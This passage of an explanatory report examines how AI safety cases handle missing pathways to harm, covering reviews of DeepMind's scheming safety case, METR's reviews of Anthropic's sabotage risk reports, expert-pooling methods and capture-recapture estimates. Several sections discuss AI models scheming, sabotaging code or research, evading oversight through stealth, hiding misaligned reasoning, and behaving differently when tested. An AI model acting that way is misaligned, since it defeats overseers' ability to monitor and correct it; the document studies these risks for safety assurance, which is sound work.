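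DeepMind justified requiring so much stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers found no detailed threat modelling or examples to support this, and looked for counterexamples. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

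Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's is above it and contradicts DeepMind's claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike case is weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because nobody there was trying to cause any. The reviewers also mention a case closer to scheming, in which a trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank about 4.9 billion euros in 2008. He clearly needed some stealth, but whether he needed "top human-level" stealth depends on a threshold that DeepMind had not defined precisely.

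DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus on situational awareness. But the reviewers point out that one of them also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how it is rewarded during training.

The reviewers listed 20 *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step of reasoning. DeepMind had already noted ten of them. Five of those concerned the oversight of AI and how much stealth a model would need to get past it, and the other five concerned the tests. Only the reviewers questioned whether situational awareness was always necessary. In this case at least, DeepMind was better at seeing weaknesses in its measurements than gaps in its list of pathways.

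DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers called these a useful starting point, but found no argument that the list was complete and no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method for finding hazards. The reviewers' own list was also unfinished, as it named further risks that they had not worked out, such as many copies of a model acting together.

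The reviewers also had doubts about the tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performs badly on such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the capabilities in real use. They did not assess confidence in the case as a whole, because they saw little value in doing so while basic objections remained unanswered.

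### A fuller case divided by pathway

In August 2026, two of the reviewers published a trial of DeepMind's safety case in a different setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how to check that the people who approve an AI system understand its risks. They imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a small team tried to build a safety case for the company, starting from DeepMind's.

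As one check, the reviewers compared the case with normal practice elsewhere and noted anything surprising. They were surprised that DeepMind had ruled out harm from scheming without first showing that every pathway to such harm requires both capabilities. In other safety-critical industries, engineers list the hazards first, and often show separately for each one that the protection against it is sufficient.

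The fuller case follows this practice. It allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, split between human malice (1 in 20,000), mistakes (1 in 40,000) and scheming (1 in 40,000). For scheming that affects the robots' software, it adds checks on the code and physical limits on the robots. It keeps DeepMind's argument as a third line of support, but Barrett and colleagues expect to remove it.

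They concluded that dividing the case by pathway and adding controls had fixed the weakness. They seem right about the form of the argument, because a reader can now see which pathways the case covers, and a newly discovered pathway adds a branch instead of refuting the central claim. But the list of pathways still has to be complete, and theirs was not. Comparing it with UK government guidance on employees who harm their own organisation, they found that they had not considered an AI that influences employees or helps a malicious employee gain skills. They had also left out an AI that gives an outsider access to the company's systems, assigning it to a separate case on misuse that they did not write.

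The draft also assigns the full 1 in 40,000 risk allowed for scheming to harm through the robots' software, which leaves none for harm through the company's other systems. Most of its evidence does not exist yet, so it supports a decision to keep investing in safeguards but not a decision to deploy.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's case was really a *control* case, one that relies on safeguards around the model, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. This matters to customers because they get the model without DeepMind's oversight. Even if the test results are the same, pathways that this oversight would block may be open at a customer's company. Barrett led both the review and this paper, so the paper develops the review's criticism but isn't independent support for it.

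### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of risk reports by the developer Anthropic. One of them, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), disputes the structure of Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating the work. METR replied that the same risks could arise without full automation, because AI progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

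METR also criticised Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees in which the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage by AI models, and both times it agreed that low risk on every pathway Anthropic listed would mean low sabotage risk overall. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers nine pathways, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers eight. The second list no longer has a separate entry for leaks that sabotage the developer. Both lists could be good enough if such leaks add little risk, so METR's agreement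 doesn't mean that either list was complete.

In 2026, METR found that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight pathways relied on the same assessment of whether the model had dangerous aims. METR thought this assessment might be unreliable if the model could tell it was being tested. An error in the assessment would weaken all three arguments at once, like a common-cause failure.

METR had much better access than the reviewers of DeepMind's case. It saw unredacted versions of both sabotage reports and questioned Anthropic's staff. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide misaligned thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. In 2026 METR dropped two significant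 and six minor objections after Anthropic made revisions. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. It didn't, but a reader can't assume that a much harsher review would have been published.

### Whether other reviewers would find the same gaps

A single review can show that a safety case is incomplete, because one good counterexample can disprove a claim about every pathway, but it can't show how many pathways are still missing or how often another team would disagree. The reviewers of DeepMind's case came close to collecting useful evidence on this. All six wrote down their doubts separately before the structured review, and those with more relevant experience found problems more readily. The published review combines their doubts, but with the separate lists, the reviewers could have counted the overlaps and estimated how much all six had missed, as researchers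 did with the two warfarin workshops. The estimate would probably have been too low, because the six had just studied the same method for reviewing safety cases.

Later, two reviewers checked different branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. That is a sensible way to catch errors, but it doesn't measure how often two people would independently raise the same objection.

Comparing the DeepMind review with METR's doesn't answer the question either. METR accepted two of Anthropic's lists, while the other team found gaps in DeepMind's, but the companies, models, claims and access all differed. A better test would give two teams the same case and the same access, and have each list pathways before reading the developer's list. METR has also tried starting from its own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from misaligned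 AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Some reports get no outside review, so the published reviews are not a random sample of safety cases. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

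## Combining conflicting breakdowns into one risk estimate

A regulator with several breakdowns of the same harm usually needs one estimate. Averaging the results works reasonably well when experts disagree only about numbers, because some of their errors cancel out, but badly when one expert has found a route to the harm that the others missed. The three analysts in the invented example put the annual chance of a very large loss at 0.2%, 1.2% and 2.6%. Combining their work can give anything from 0.85% to 3.5%, depending on the method.

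### Spread within a tree and between trees

Let Q be the risk and S the structure of the breakdown. Someone who is unsure about both can split the variance of Q, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

Var(Q) = E[Var(Q|S)] + Var(E[Q|S])

This is the law of total variance, where E stands for an average. E[Var(Q|S)] is the average spread *within* a structure, which comes from uncertain numbers, with each structure weighted by how plausible it is. Var(E[Q|S]) is the spread *between* the structures' average results.

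Analysts who propagate uncertainty through a single tree capture the spread within it but miss the spread between trees, however many random values they draw. Murray and colleagues draw from several experts' ranges, but they run all the values for each scenario through the same model.

Suppose Analyst 1 does this and gets a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.1 percentage points. If the three analysts' trees are equally plausible, the standard deviation between their estimates is 0.97 percentage points, almost ten times as large.

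Analyst 1 also misses the spread within the other trees. In Analyst 3's tree, the risk is 12.8% if the criminals' AI model is very capable and 0.003% if it isn't, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.1 percentage points even before counting uncertainty in the other numbers. The within-tree part of the formula is therefore the larger one in this example, but only someone who includes Analyst 3's tree will see that. Even the full formula can understate the uncertainty, because a tree that nobody has drawn contributes to neither part.

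### Pooling the three results

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 1.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.85% |
| Range | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| One tree with both the fraud pathway and the hidden factor | 3.5% |

The equal-weight average treats each tree as having a one-in-three chance of being right. Analyst 2's fraud pathway has a probability of 1% a year, but it adds only a third of a percentage point to the average because the other two trees omit it. If ten analysts had worked on the problem and only one had thought of fraud, it would add a tenth of a point, even though the danger to the firm would be the same.

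To get the geometric mean, you multiply the three estimates and take the cube root. An estimate that is ten times too high cancels one that is ten times too low, which makes sense if the analysts make independent errors about the same quantity. But the geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and one very low estimate pulls it down a long way. Here it is 0.85%, less than the 1% from fraud alone. The Reactor Safety Study's figure for its control rods had the same problem on a larger scale.

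Reporting the range of analysts' estimates at least keeps their disagreement visible, but the range isn't a confidence interval, and it depends entirely on the highest and lowest estimates.

The last row of the table puts Analyst 2's fraud pathway and Analyst 3's hidden factor into one tree. Intrusion then has a probability of 2.6% and fraud 1%, and an OR gate joins them:

1 − (1 − 0.0256) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.035, or 3.5% a year.

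This is higher than any of the three original estimates. No weighted average could have produced it, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates.

### Adding pathways and weighting alternatives

Analysts 1 and 2 differ because Analyst 1 left out a pathway, not because they have rival theories. If criminals can defraud the firm without breaking in, they can do so whether or not Analyst 1 thought of it, and Analyst 1 would probably agree once shown the pathway. When one expert has left out a valid pathway, the others should add it to the tree, because averaging the estimates would give it too little weight. The same applies to a forgotten safeguard, although adding it lowers the estimate.

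Sometimes the analysts can't tell whether a pathway is valid, for example because the firm may require two people to approve every large payment. They can ask the firm, or add the approval as another step with its own probability.

Analysts 1 and 3 disagree about whether the later steps of an intrusion all depend on how capable the AI model is. Only one of them can be right, so a single tree can't include both views. It is reasonable to give each view a weight.

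Seismologists organise such choices in a *logic tree*. Each node is a question about how to build the model, each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and each complete path through the tree gives a finished model. An event tree shows what might happen, while a logic tree shows which model of it might be right. The analysts' two questions give four models:

| | Intrusion steps independent | Intrusion steps share a hidden factor |
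|---|---|---|
| Without fraud pathway | 0.2% (Analyst 1) | 2.6% (Analyst 3) |
| With fraud pathway | 1.2% (Analyst 2) | 3.5% (nobody) |

Averaging the three analysts' results leaves out the fourth model only because none of them drew it. If everyone now accepts the fraud pathway, they can delete the top row. Weighting the two remaining models equally gives 2.4%, almost twice the original average.

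Merging the trees also raises the question of whether success at fraud depends on the AI model's capability, which none of the analysts has answered. The 3.5% estimate was calculated as if it doesn't, but a better model would presumably write more convincing messages. In Analyst 3's tree, each later step of an intrusion is four times as likely as average with a very capable model and a quarter as likely otherwise. If the last two steps of the fraud varied in the same way, the probability of fraud would be 3.25% and the total would be 5.4%. People who merge trees therefore need to ask the experts about dependence again.

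### How seismologists combine expert views

To help decide how strong a nuclear plant must be, seismologists estimate how often the ground at the site will shake by more than a given amount. They disagree about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed a procedure for such studies. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

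The procedure has four levels of increasing cost and complexity. US plants used Level 3 when they reassessed their earthquake hazard after the Fukushima accident. In a Level 3 study, a small team gathers the available data and models with help from outside experts. They discuss the data at a first workshop, and at a second, supporters of rival models defend their models against criticism. The team then builds a logic tree, which a peer-review panel challenges at a third workshop. The supporters of the models don't vote, and the team must represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the distribution around it and its upper and lower limits.

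The NRC says teams must leave out a model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a low weight just to include everyone's ideas. Even with a weight of only 5%, a model whose result is 100 times as high as the rest accounts for 84% of the average. But the NRC also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow, partly because experts may consider only published models, which may not cover the full range of possibilities.

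Several of the precautions address people's reluctance to change their minds. The NRC suggests showing the team early results as changes from a base case, without the actual strength of the shaking, so that nobody becomes attached to a particular answer. It also recommends against writing up preliminary models in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into a draft may resist revising it.

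In a SSHAC process, experts are expected to learn from each other before they answer the questions. This suits structural disagreement much better than conventional expert elicitation, which relies on experts arriving able to answer. Analyst 1 would hear about the fraud pathway in the first discussion, and Analysts 1 and 3 would have to explain why they think the steps are or aren't related.

SSHAC can't show that the final distribution is right. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test could prove this, so confidence has to come from how well the team followed the process and from the panel's approval. A panel with the same background as the team could approve a tree with a pathway missing. AI risk analysts would also have to adapt the procedure with little guidance. The NRC thinks it can be applied to other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanoes, but says there is too little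 experience to write detailed instructions even for those.

### Where weights can come from

SSHAC teams choose their weights by judgement and have to justify them in writing. Other methods base the weights on how well each model or expert has performed.

*Bayesian model averaging* starts with a weight for each model. The analyst multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what was later observed, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop supported using several models of AI risk, note that climate scientists and epidemiologists use this method. In weather forecasting, it has given narrower prediction ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

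But weather forecasters can check their models every day. Suppose we weight the three analysts equally, and then ten similar firms, all facing criminals with the same AI model, go a year without a very large loss. The weights would change only from 33% each to 36%, 33% and 31%. With a hundred such firms, they would become about 43%, 16% and 42%.

Analyst 2 loses the most weight, even though the fraud pathway may be real and Analyst 2 may only have set its probability too high. Analysts 1 and 3 still have almost equal weight. Under Analyst 3's tree, we would expect a year without losses unless the criminals' AI model is very capable, so a quiet year is weak evidence about whether the steps share a hidden factor. It is even weaker evidence about what would happen in a year when criminals have a better model.

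Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the models is right. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to whichever model fits best, even if all the models leave out the same pathway to harm.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts instead of models. The experts first answer test questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. Experts score well for *calibration* if about half the true values fall below their middle estimates and about 90% fall within their ranges, and for *information* if their ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

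Calibration greatly affects the weights. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions. If one true value falls below the expert's ranges, one falls above, and the other 18 split evenly around the middle estimates, the calibration score is 1, the maximum. If five fall below, five fall above, and the other ten split evenly, the score is about 0.0001. This is a sensible penalty for the kind of overconfidence the embankment engineers showed.

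However, the test questions don't measure how good analysts are at finding pathways. Analyst 2 might do badly on them and still be the only one to think of fraud. If the organisers then gave Analyst 2's whole tree a weight of zero, the fraud pathway would disappear. They could avoid this by collecting everyone's pathways first, agreeing on a merged tree, and using the performance weights only for its numbers.

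Research on expert judgement has often focused on numerical estimates too. *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* (Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues, 2001) describes a European project that applied five structured methods to an estimation problem from reactor safety. The project was also meant to compare methods for developing scenarios, but that phase remained preliminary.

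### Whether a weight on a model is a probability

To average over the branches of a logic tree, analysts borrow a rule from probability theory. If H₁ to Hₙ are the possible models and E is the harm, then

P(E) = P(E|H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E|Hₙ) × P(Hₙ).

The rule holds only if exactly one of the models is true, so they must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. According to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, seismologists generally agree that the branches of a logic tree should meet these conditions, but have argued since 2005 about what the branches and their weights mean. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, questioned whether real logic trees can meet the conditions.

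The three analysts' trees overlap, because Analyst 2's contains all of Analyst 1's, and none of them includes both fraud and the hidden factor. The overlap also makes the equal-weight average depend on how many people drew the same tree. If five more analysts copied Analyst 1's tree from a textbook, the average would fall from 1.3% to 0.62%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the firm.

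Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, use biased coins to illustrate the problem. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks one of the boys at random, and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is about 54%. If they pick a boy and a coin again before every toss, the long-run share of heads will also be about 54%. But if they pick once and keep tossing the same coin, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin.

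Marzocchi and colleagues think alternative models of earthquake hazard are like the coin that someone picks once, because the same model should apply every year, whichever it is. So they prefer to report the whole distribution over the branches, and they reject some practitioners' view that the average *is* the hazard and that the spread around it has no probabilistic meaning.

The average is still the right number for some purposes. Someone betting on a single toss should put the chance of heads at 54% in either case. But the average can be badly misleading for repeated tosses. The chance of ten heads in a row is 0.2% if they pick a new coin each time, but 2.7% if they keep the same one. A regulator who approves many AI systems using the same risk model is like someone who keeps the same coin, because an error in the model would affect every approval.

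Musson defends treating the weights as probabilities in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*. He agrees that no model is true but argues that some are better than others, so a weight can be the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Because exactly one model must be the best, the weights obey the rules of probability.

This answers the objection about the rules, but the best model on a list can still be a poor one. Suppose the hidden factor is real and everyone is certain that Analyst 3's tree is the best of the three. That tree then gets a weight of 100%, and the resulting estimate of 2.6% still leaves out fraud.

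Marzocchi and colleagues propose *ensemble modelling* instead. They treat the branches' results as a sample of what informed experts might conclude, and use it to estimate the full distribution of those conclusions. The weights should reflect both how much confidence each model deserves and how closely the models resemble each other, which would deal with the five textbook copies. But the method requires an unbiased sample, and the sample will be biased if most analysts have missed the same pathway. The debate has continued, and *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* (Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2023) proposes another interpretation, which combines two concepts of probability.

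### Bounds and sensitivity tests

Analysts who don't trust any set of weights can calculate *probability bounds*, the lowest and highest results consistent with what everyone accepts. Suppose the three analysts agree that fraud has a probability of 1%, and agree on the average for each step of an intrusion but not on how the steps are related. As before, the probability of the intrusion pathway could be anywhere from zero to 5%, so the total must be between 1% and 6%.

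These bounds follow from stated assumptions, unlike the range of the three estimates, and they rule out some answers. Analyst 1's 0.2% and the geometric mean of 0.85% are both too low for anyone who accepts the fraud pathway. However, the interval is wide, and the bounds don't show which part of it is most likely. The true risk could also be above 6% if another pathway is missing.

US nuclear guidance mostly avoids weights as well. In NUREG-1855, the NRC says analysts can put several models into a probabilistic risk assessment and weight them, but calls this "not typical". The exceptions it mentions are the SSHAC procedure and NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe reactor accidents. Usually, a plant's operator identifies the modelling choices relevant to the decision and tests whether credible alternatives could change it. For each choice, the NRC wants to know which part of the analysis it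 affects, what the analysts assumed, how that assumption changes the result and whether it errs on the side of caution.

An operator can also adopt a *consensus model*, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used by the relevant group. According to the NRC, using one essentially removes the need to deal with that uncertainty. This makes regulation more predictable, but consensus isn't evidence that the model is correct. For example, the DIGMAP participants may have agreed on the wrong common-cause groups.

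Sensitivity tests let a reader see which assumption most affects the result, while an average mixes them all together. But analysts have to test combinations of assumptions. If they start with Analyst 1's tree and change one assumption at a time, they get 1.2% and 2.6%. They miss the 3.5% estimate and the 5.4% they would get if the hidden factor affected fraud as well.

### Estimating how many pathways are missing

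Weights, bounds and sensitivity tests apply only to pathways that someone has listed. The overlap between independent lists gives a rough idea of how many pathways are missing from all of them, as in the workshops at the warfarin clinic.

Suppose one expert lists 20 pathways, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's pathways, so the same reasoning as at the clinic gives a total of 30:

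N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and the general technique *capture-recapture*, because they use it to count animals that they catch, mark, release and catch again. The two experts have found 25 different pathways between them (20 + 15 − 10), so the estimate implies that 5 are unseen.

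The formula tends to be unreliable when the lists are short. For two people checking a piece of software, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a correction by Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In this example it gives 29.5, hardly any change. But for lists of 5 and 4 items that share one item, it lowers the estimate from 20 to 14.

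Both versions assume that the experts work independently and that no pathway is easier to find than another. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports that a wrong assumption about how the lists are related significantly affected every estimator it examined. Two lists alone aren't enough to tell whether the assumption is wrong.

Similar training makes the estimate too low, as the shared diagram probably did at the clinic. Suppose there are 60 pathways, but the experts' training covers only 30 of them. If they search independently among those 30, they could easily produce the lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common. The formula would still give 30, and nothing in the lists would show that the other 30 pathways exist.

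The estimate is also far too low in less extreme cases. Suppose there are 40 pathways, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each of two experts has an 80% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each expert lists 18 pathways and 13 appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 25. The experts have found 23 between them, so they would conclude that only about 2 are missing, when the true number is 17.

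By contrast, when experts divide the work between them, their lists share few items, so the estimate is too high. Lists that aren't independent at all can give absurd results. For example, Analyst 1 listed one pathway, and Analyst 2 accepted it and added another, so the formula estimates 1 × 2 / 1 = 2 pathways in total, with none missing. It gives this false reassurance whenever one list contains all of the other.

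### Tests on documents with known defects

Software engineers have tested these estimates by giving inspectors documents whose defects the researchers already knew. An early study, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995), found that the method underestimated the number of remaining defects because its assumptions didn't fully hold. A correction based on past experience improved the estimates.

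*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used a larger set of results from professionals at a NASA centre. Six to eight inspectors had separately read each of eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. For every possible smaller group of inspectors, the researchers applied six estimators to the defects the group had found and compared the estimates with the known totals.

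The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, none of the estimators met the researchers' standard, which ruled out typical errors above 20% and occasional wild overestimates. The estimator they thought best for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. With four or more inspectors, the best results came from estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others.

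For that situation Briand and colleagues recommend the *jackknife*, which uses the number of items that only a few inspectors found, because the more items only one person noticed, the more are probably still missing. For the lists of 20 and 15, the simplest version starts with the 25 items found so far and adds half of the 15 that only one expert listed, which gives 32.5 instead of 30. Two experts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation would be worth doing with five or six.

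Even a rough estimate can improve a decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections and found that using Chapman's version to decide whether to reinspect a document worked better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

The method is likely to do worse on pathways to harm than on software documents. Two people had to consolidate the NASA inspectors' lists because inspectors could describe the same defect differently. Pathways are harder to match, since one expert may write "fraud" where another lists five kinds of fraud. The totals treated as correct in the NASA test may also have been too low. In some of the documents, the known defects were those that engineers found in later stages of development, so a defect that nobody noticed would not have counted.

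AI developers could apply capture-recapture to *red-teaming*, in which evaluators search a system for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean that the risk is low, and that the result can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the AI can use. If two red teams find nothing, the method gives no estimate, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. If they find many of the same problems, the developer should check whether they had the same instructions before concluding that few problems remain.

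### Why the number of missing pathways doesn't give their probability

We can estimate that 5 pathways are unseen without knowing how likely any of them is. Suppose the 25 known pathways have a combined probability of 1%. The unseen ones would add 0.2 percentage points if they were just as likely on average, but they could add much more because one pathway can outweigh all the others, as the pair of valves did in the shutdown example.

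It is risky to assume that missing pathways are less likely than known ones, although this may usually be true because people tend to think of common causes first. The hospital teams left out omitted doses, the most common type of medication error in their own records. The assumption is even riskier with attackers, because a pathway that defenders have overlooked has no defences.

The estimated number of unseen pathways is more useful for deciding whether to keep looking than for calculating risk. If two experts with similar backgrounds produce an estimate of 5, the true number is probably higher, and consulting a third expert from a different field would help more than refining the calculation. Any pathway the third expert finds can go into the tree with its own probability.

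## What disagreement does to confidence in a safety case

A regulator who receives a safety case has to decide how much to trust it. This is harder when experts disagree about how AI could cause harm. If one expert includes a pathway to harm that the developer left out, the regulator has a reason to doubt that the developer's list is complete.

### How doubts add up

Suppose a safety case lists five pathways to harm and claims that a safeguard blocks each one. The conclusion depends on all five claims being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, confident that all five are true. If they aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is lowest when no two claims can be false together, because the five 5% chances of error then add up to 25%, and highest when one claim being false means that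 all of them are.

The conclusion also depends on the list being complete. A 10% doubt about that lowers the reviewer's confidence to 70% if all the claims are independent, and to no lower than 65% if they are not. Even if more testing made the reviewer certain of all five safeguards, their confidence in the conclusion would be only 90%, because the doubt about the list would remain.

Higher confidence that all five claims hold can come with a higher chance that all five are false. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all five hold is 77%, and the chance that all five are false is about 3 in 10 million. If one shared flaw would defeat all the safeguards, those figures rise to 95% and 5%.

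### When the argument itself may be wrong

A 30% doubt about a safety case is not a 30% chance of harm, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. To get from one to the other, a reviewer also needs to estimate the risk if the argument fails:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, and the reviewer has a 5% doubt about the argument. The total is

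0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595, or about 0.06%.

This total is six times the figure in the safety case, and 84% of it comes from doubt about whether the argument is sound. If better safeguards cut the risk under a sound argument to zero, the total would fall only to 0.05%. Halving the doubt instead would lower it to 0.035%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends a version of this formula for refining a risk estimate.

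The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Someone who is 99% sure that a safety argument is sound can use it to cut their estimate of the danger by at most a factor of 100, however small the probability of disaster given in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper suggests that the assessment had roughly a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and that this chance of error mostly determines the upper limit on the risk.

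But an upper limit can be far above the actual risk. If the assessment had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster would be only one in a million even then, the doubt would add one in 100 million to the total risk. For a new kind of AI system, the risk if the argument fails is often the hardest number to estimate. Other experts' breakdowns are one of the few sources for that estimate, since they show how large the risk would be if the developer had the structure wrong.

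### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby also developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and then trying to break it. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the claims below it. The developer states any condition a step depends on as a *side-claim*. For example, "the system is safe" doesn't follow from "hazards A and B are under control" unless A and B are the only hazards, so the developer has to state and support the side-claim that there are no others.

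The developer and outside challengers then look for defeaters. A defeater may show that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence is good but doesn't support it. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, the safety case should record the defeaters and how the developer dealt with them, so that readers can judge how confident to be in the case. Until the developer has answered a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

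Some doubts will remain, and the developer may accept one as a *residual doubt* after showing that the risk it poses is negligible. But the developer also has to consider how many of these doubts there are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks code and leaves some warnings for people to review. Ten warnings might be acceptable, but not 100.

The aim of a safety case is a conclusion so well supported that no credible new information would change it. Structural disagreement makes this very hard, because a pathway to harm from another expert's tree could change the conclusion. Whether it does depends largely on who decides if the pathway is credible.

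### A cyber safety case and fifty simulated experts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an *inability* argument, which claims that an AI system isn't capable of causing a particular harm, in this case cyberattacks. Nobody can test an AI for types of attack that don't exist yet, so the argument relied partly on the developer's response after release. In the part they examined, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the AI.

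Barrett and colleagues assigned seven illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90% to this part of the argument, three for the evidence and four for side-claims, such as that a shutdown drill represents a real emergency. Multiplying them gives 17%. The more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150%, so it gives zero. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, and this is only a small part of a full safety case.

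They also wanted a repeatable way to rate defeaters, so they had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now long out of date, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The simulated experts estimated how likely each of eight defeaters, taken from a published template for the cyber argument, was to be valid. They then saw a summary of everyone's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. They rated seven as 62% to 73% likely to be valid, including that serious attacks may go undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. They gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

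If these ratings were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them is valid would be about 1 in 3,700. If the defeaters depended on each other as closely as possible, the chance would still be only 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected that further work on the safety case would deal with most of the defeaters.

The ratings are weak evidence because all 50 experts were the same model, like the five in SaferAI's study. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, the results varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, as one would expect from a single model. In a test on 100 forecasting questions, the simulated experts' probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than human forecasters' did. But a forecaster can achieve that without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, for example by giving the average rate every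 time. Seven quite different objections also got nearly the same rating, which is a little suspicious.

Their advice on which defeaters to tackle first seems more useful than the ratings. They advise developers to start with those that attack the reasoning or would force them to restructure the argument, then rank the rest by how likely they are to be valid, how much they affect confidence and how much work they would take to resolve. A dispute about a missing pathway would then come before one about a test score, which makes sense because a new pathway could make the test irrelevant.

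### Whether confidence should be a number

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence. The developers had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past cases. When Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, they often got implausible answers.

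In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a safety case argues that the developer has eliminated each hazard on a list. The technique gives about 90% confidence that the system is safe when confidence that the list is complete is 99.9%. When they lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86%. So a reviewer could be almost certain that the list was incomplete and still get a reassuring result.

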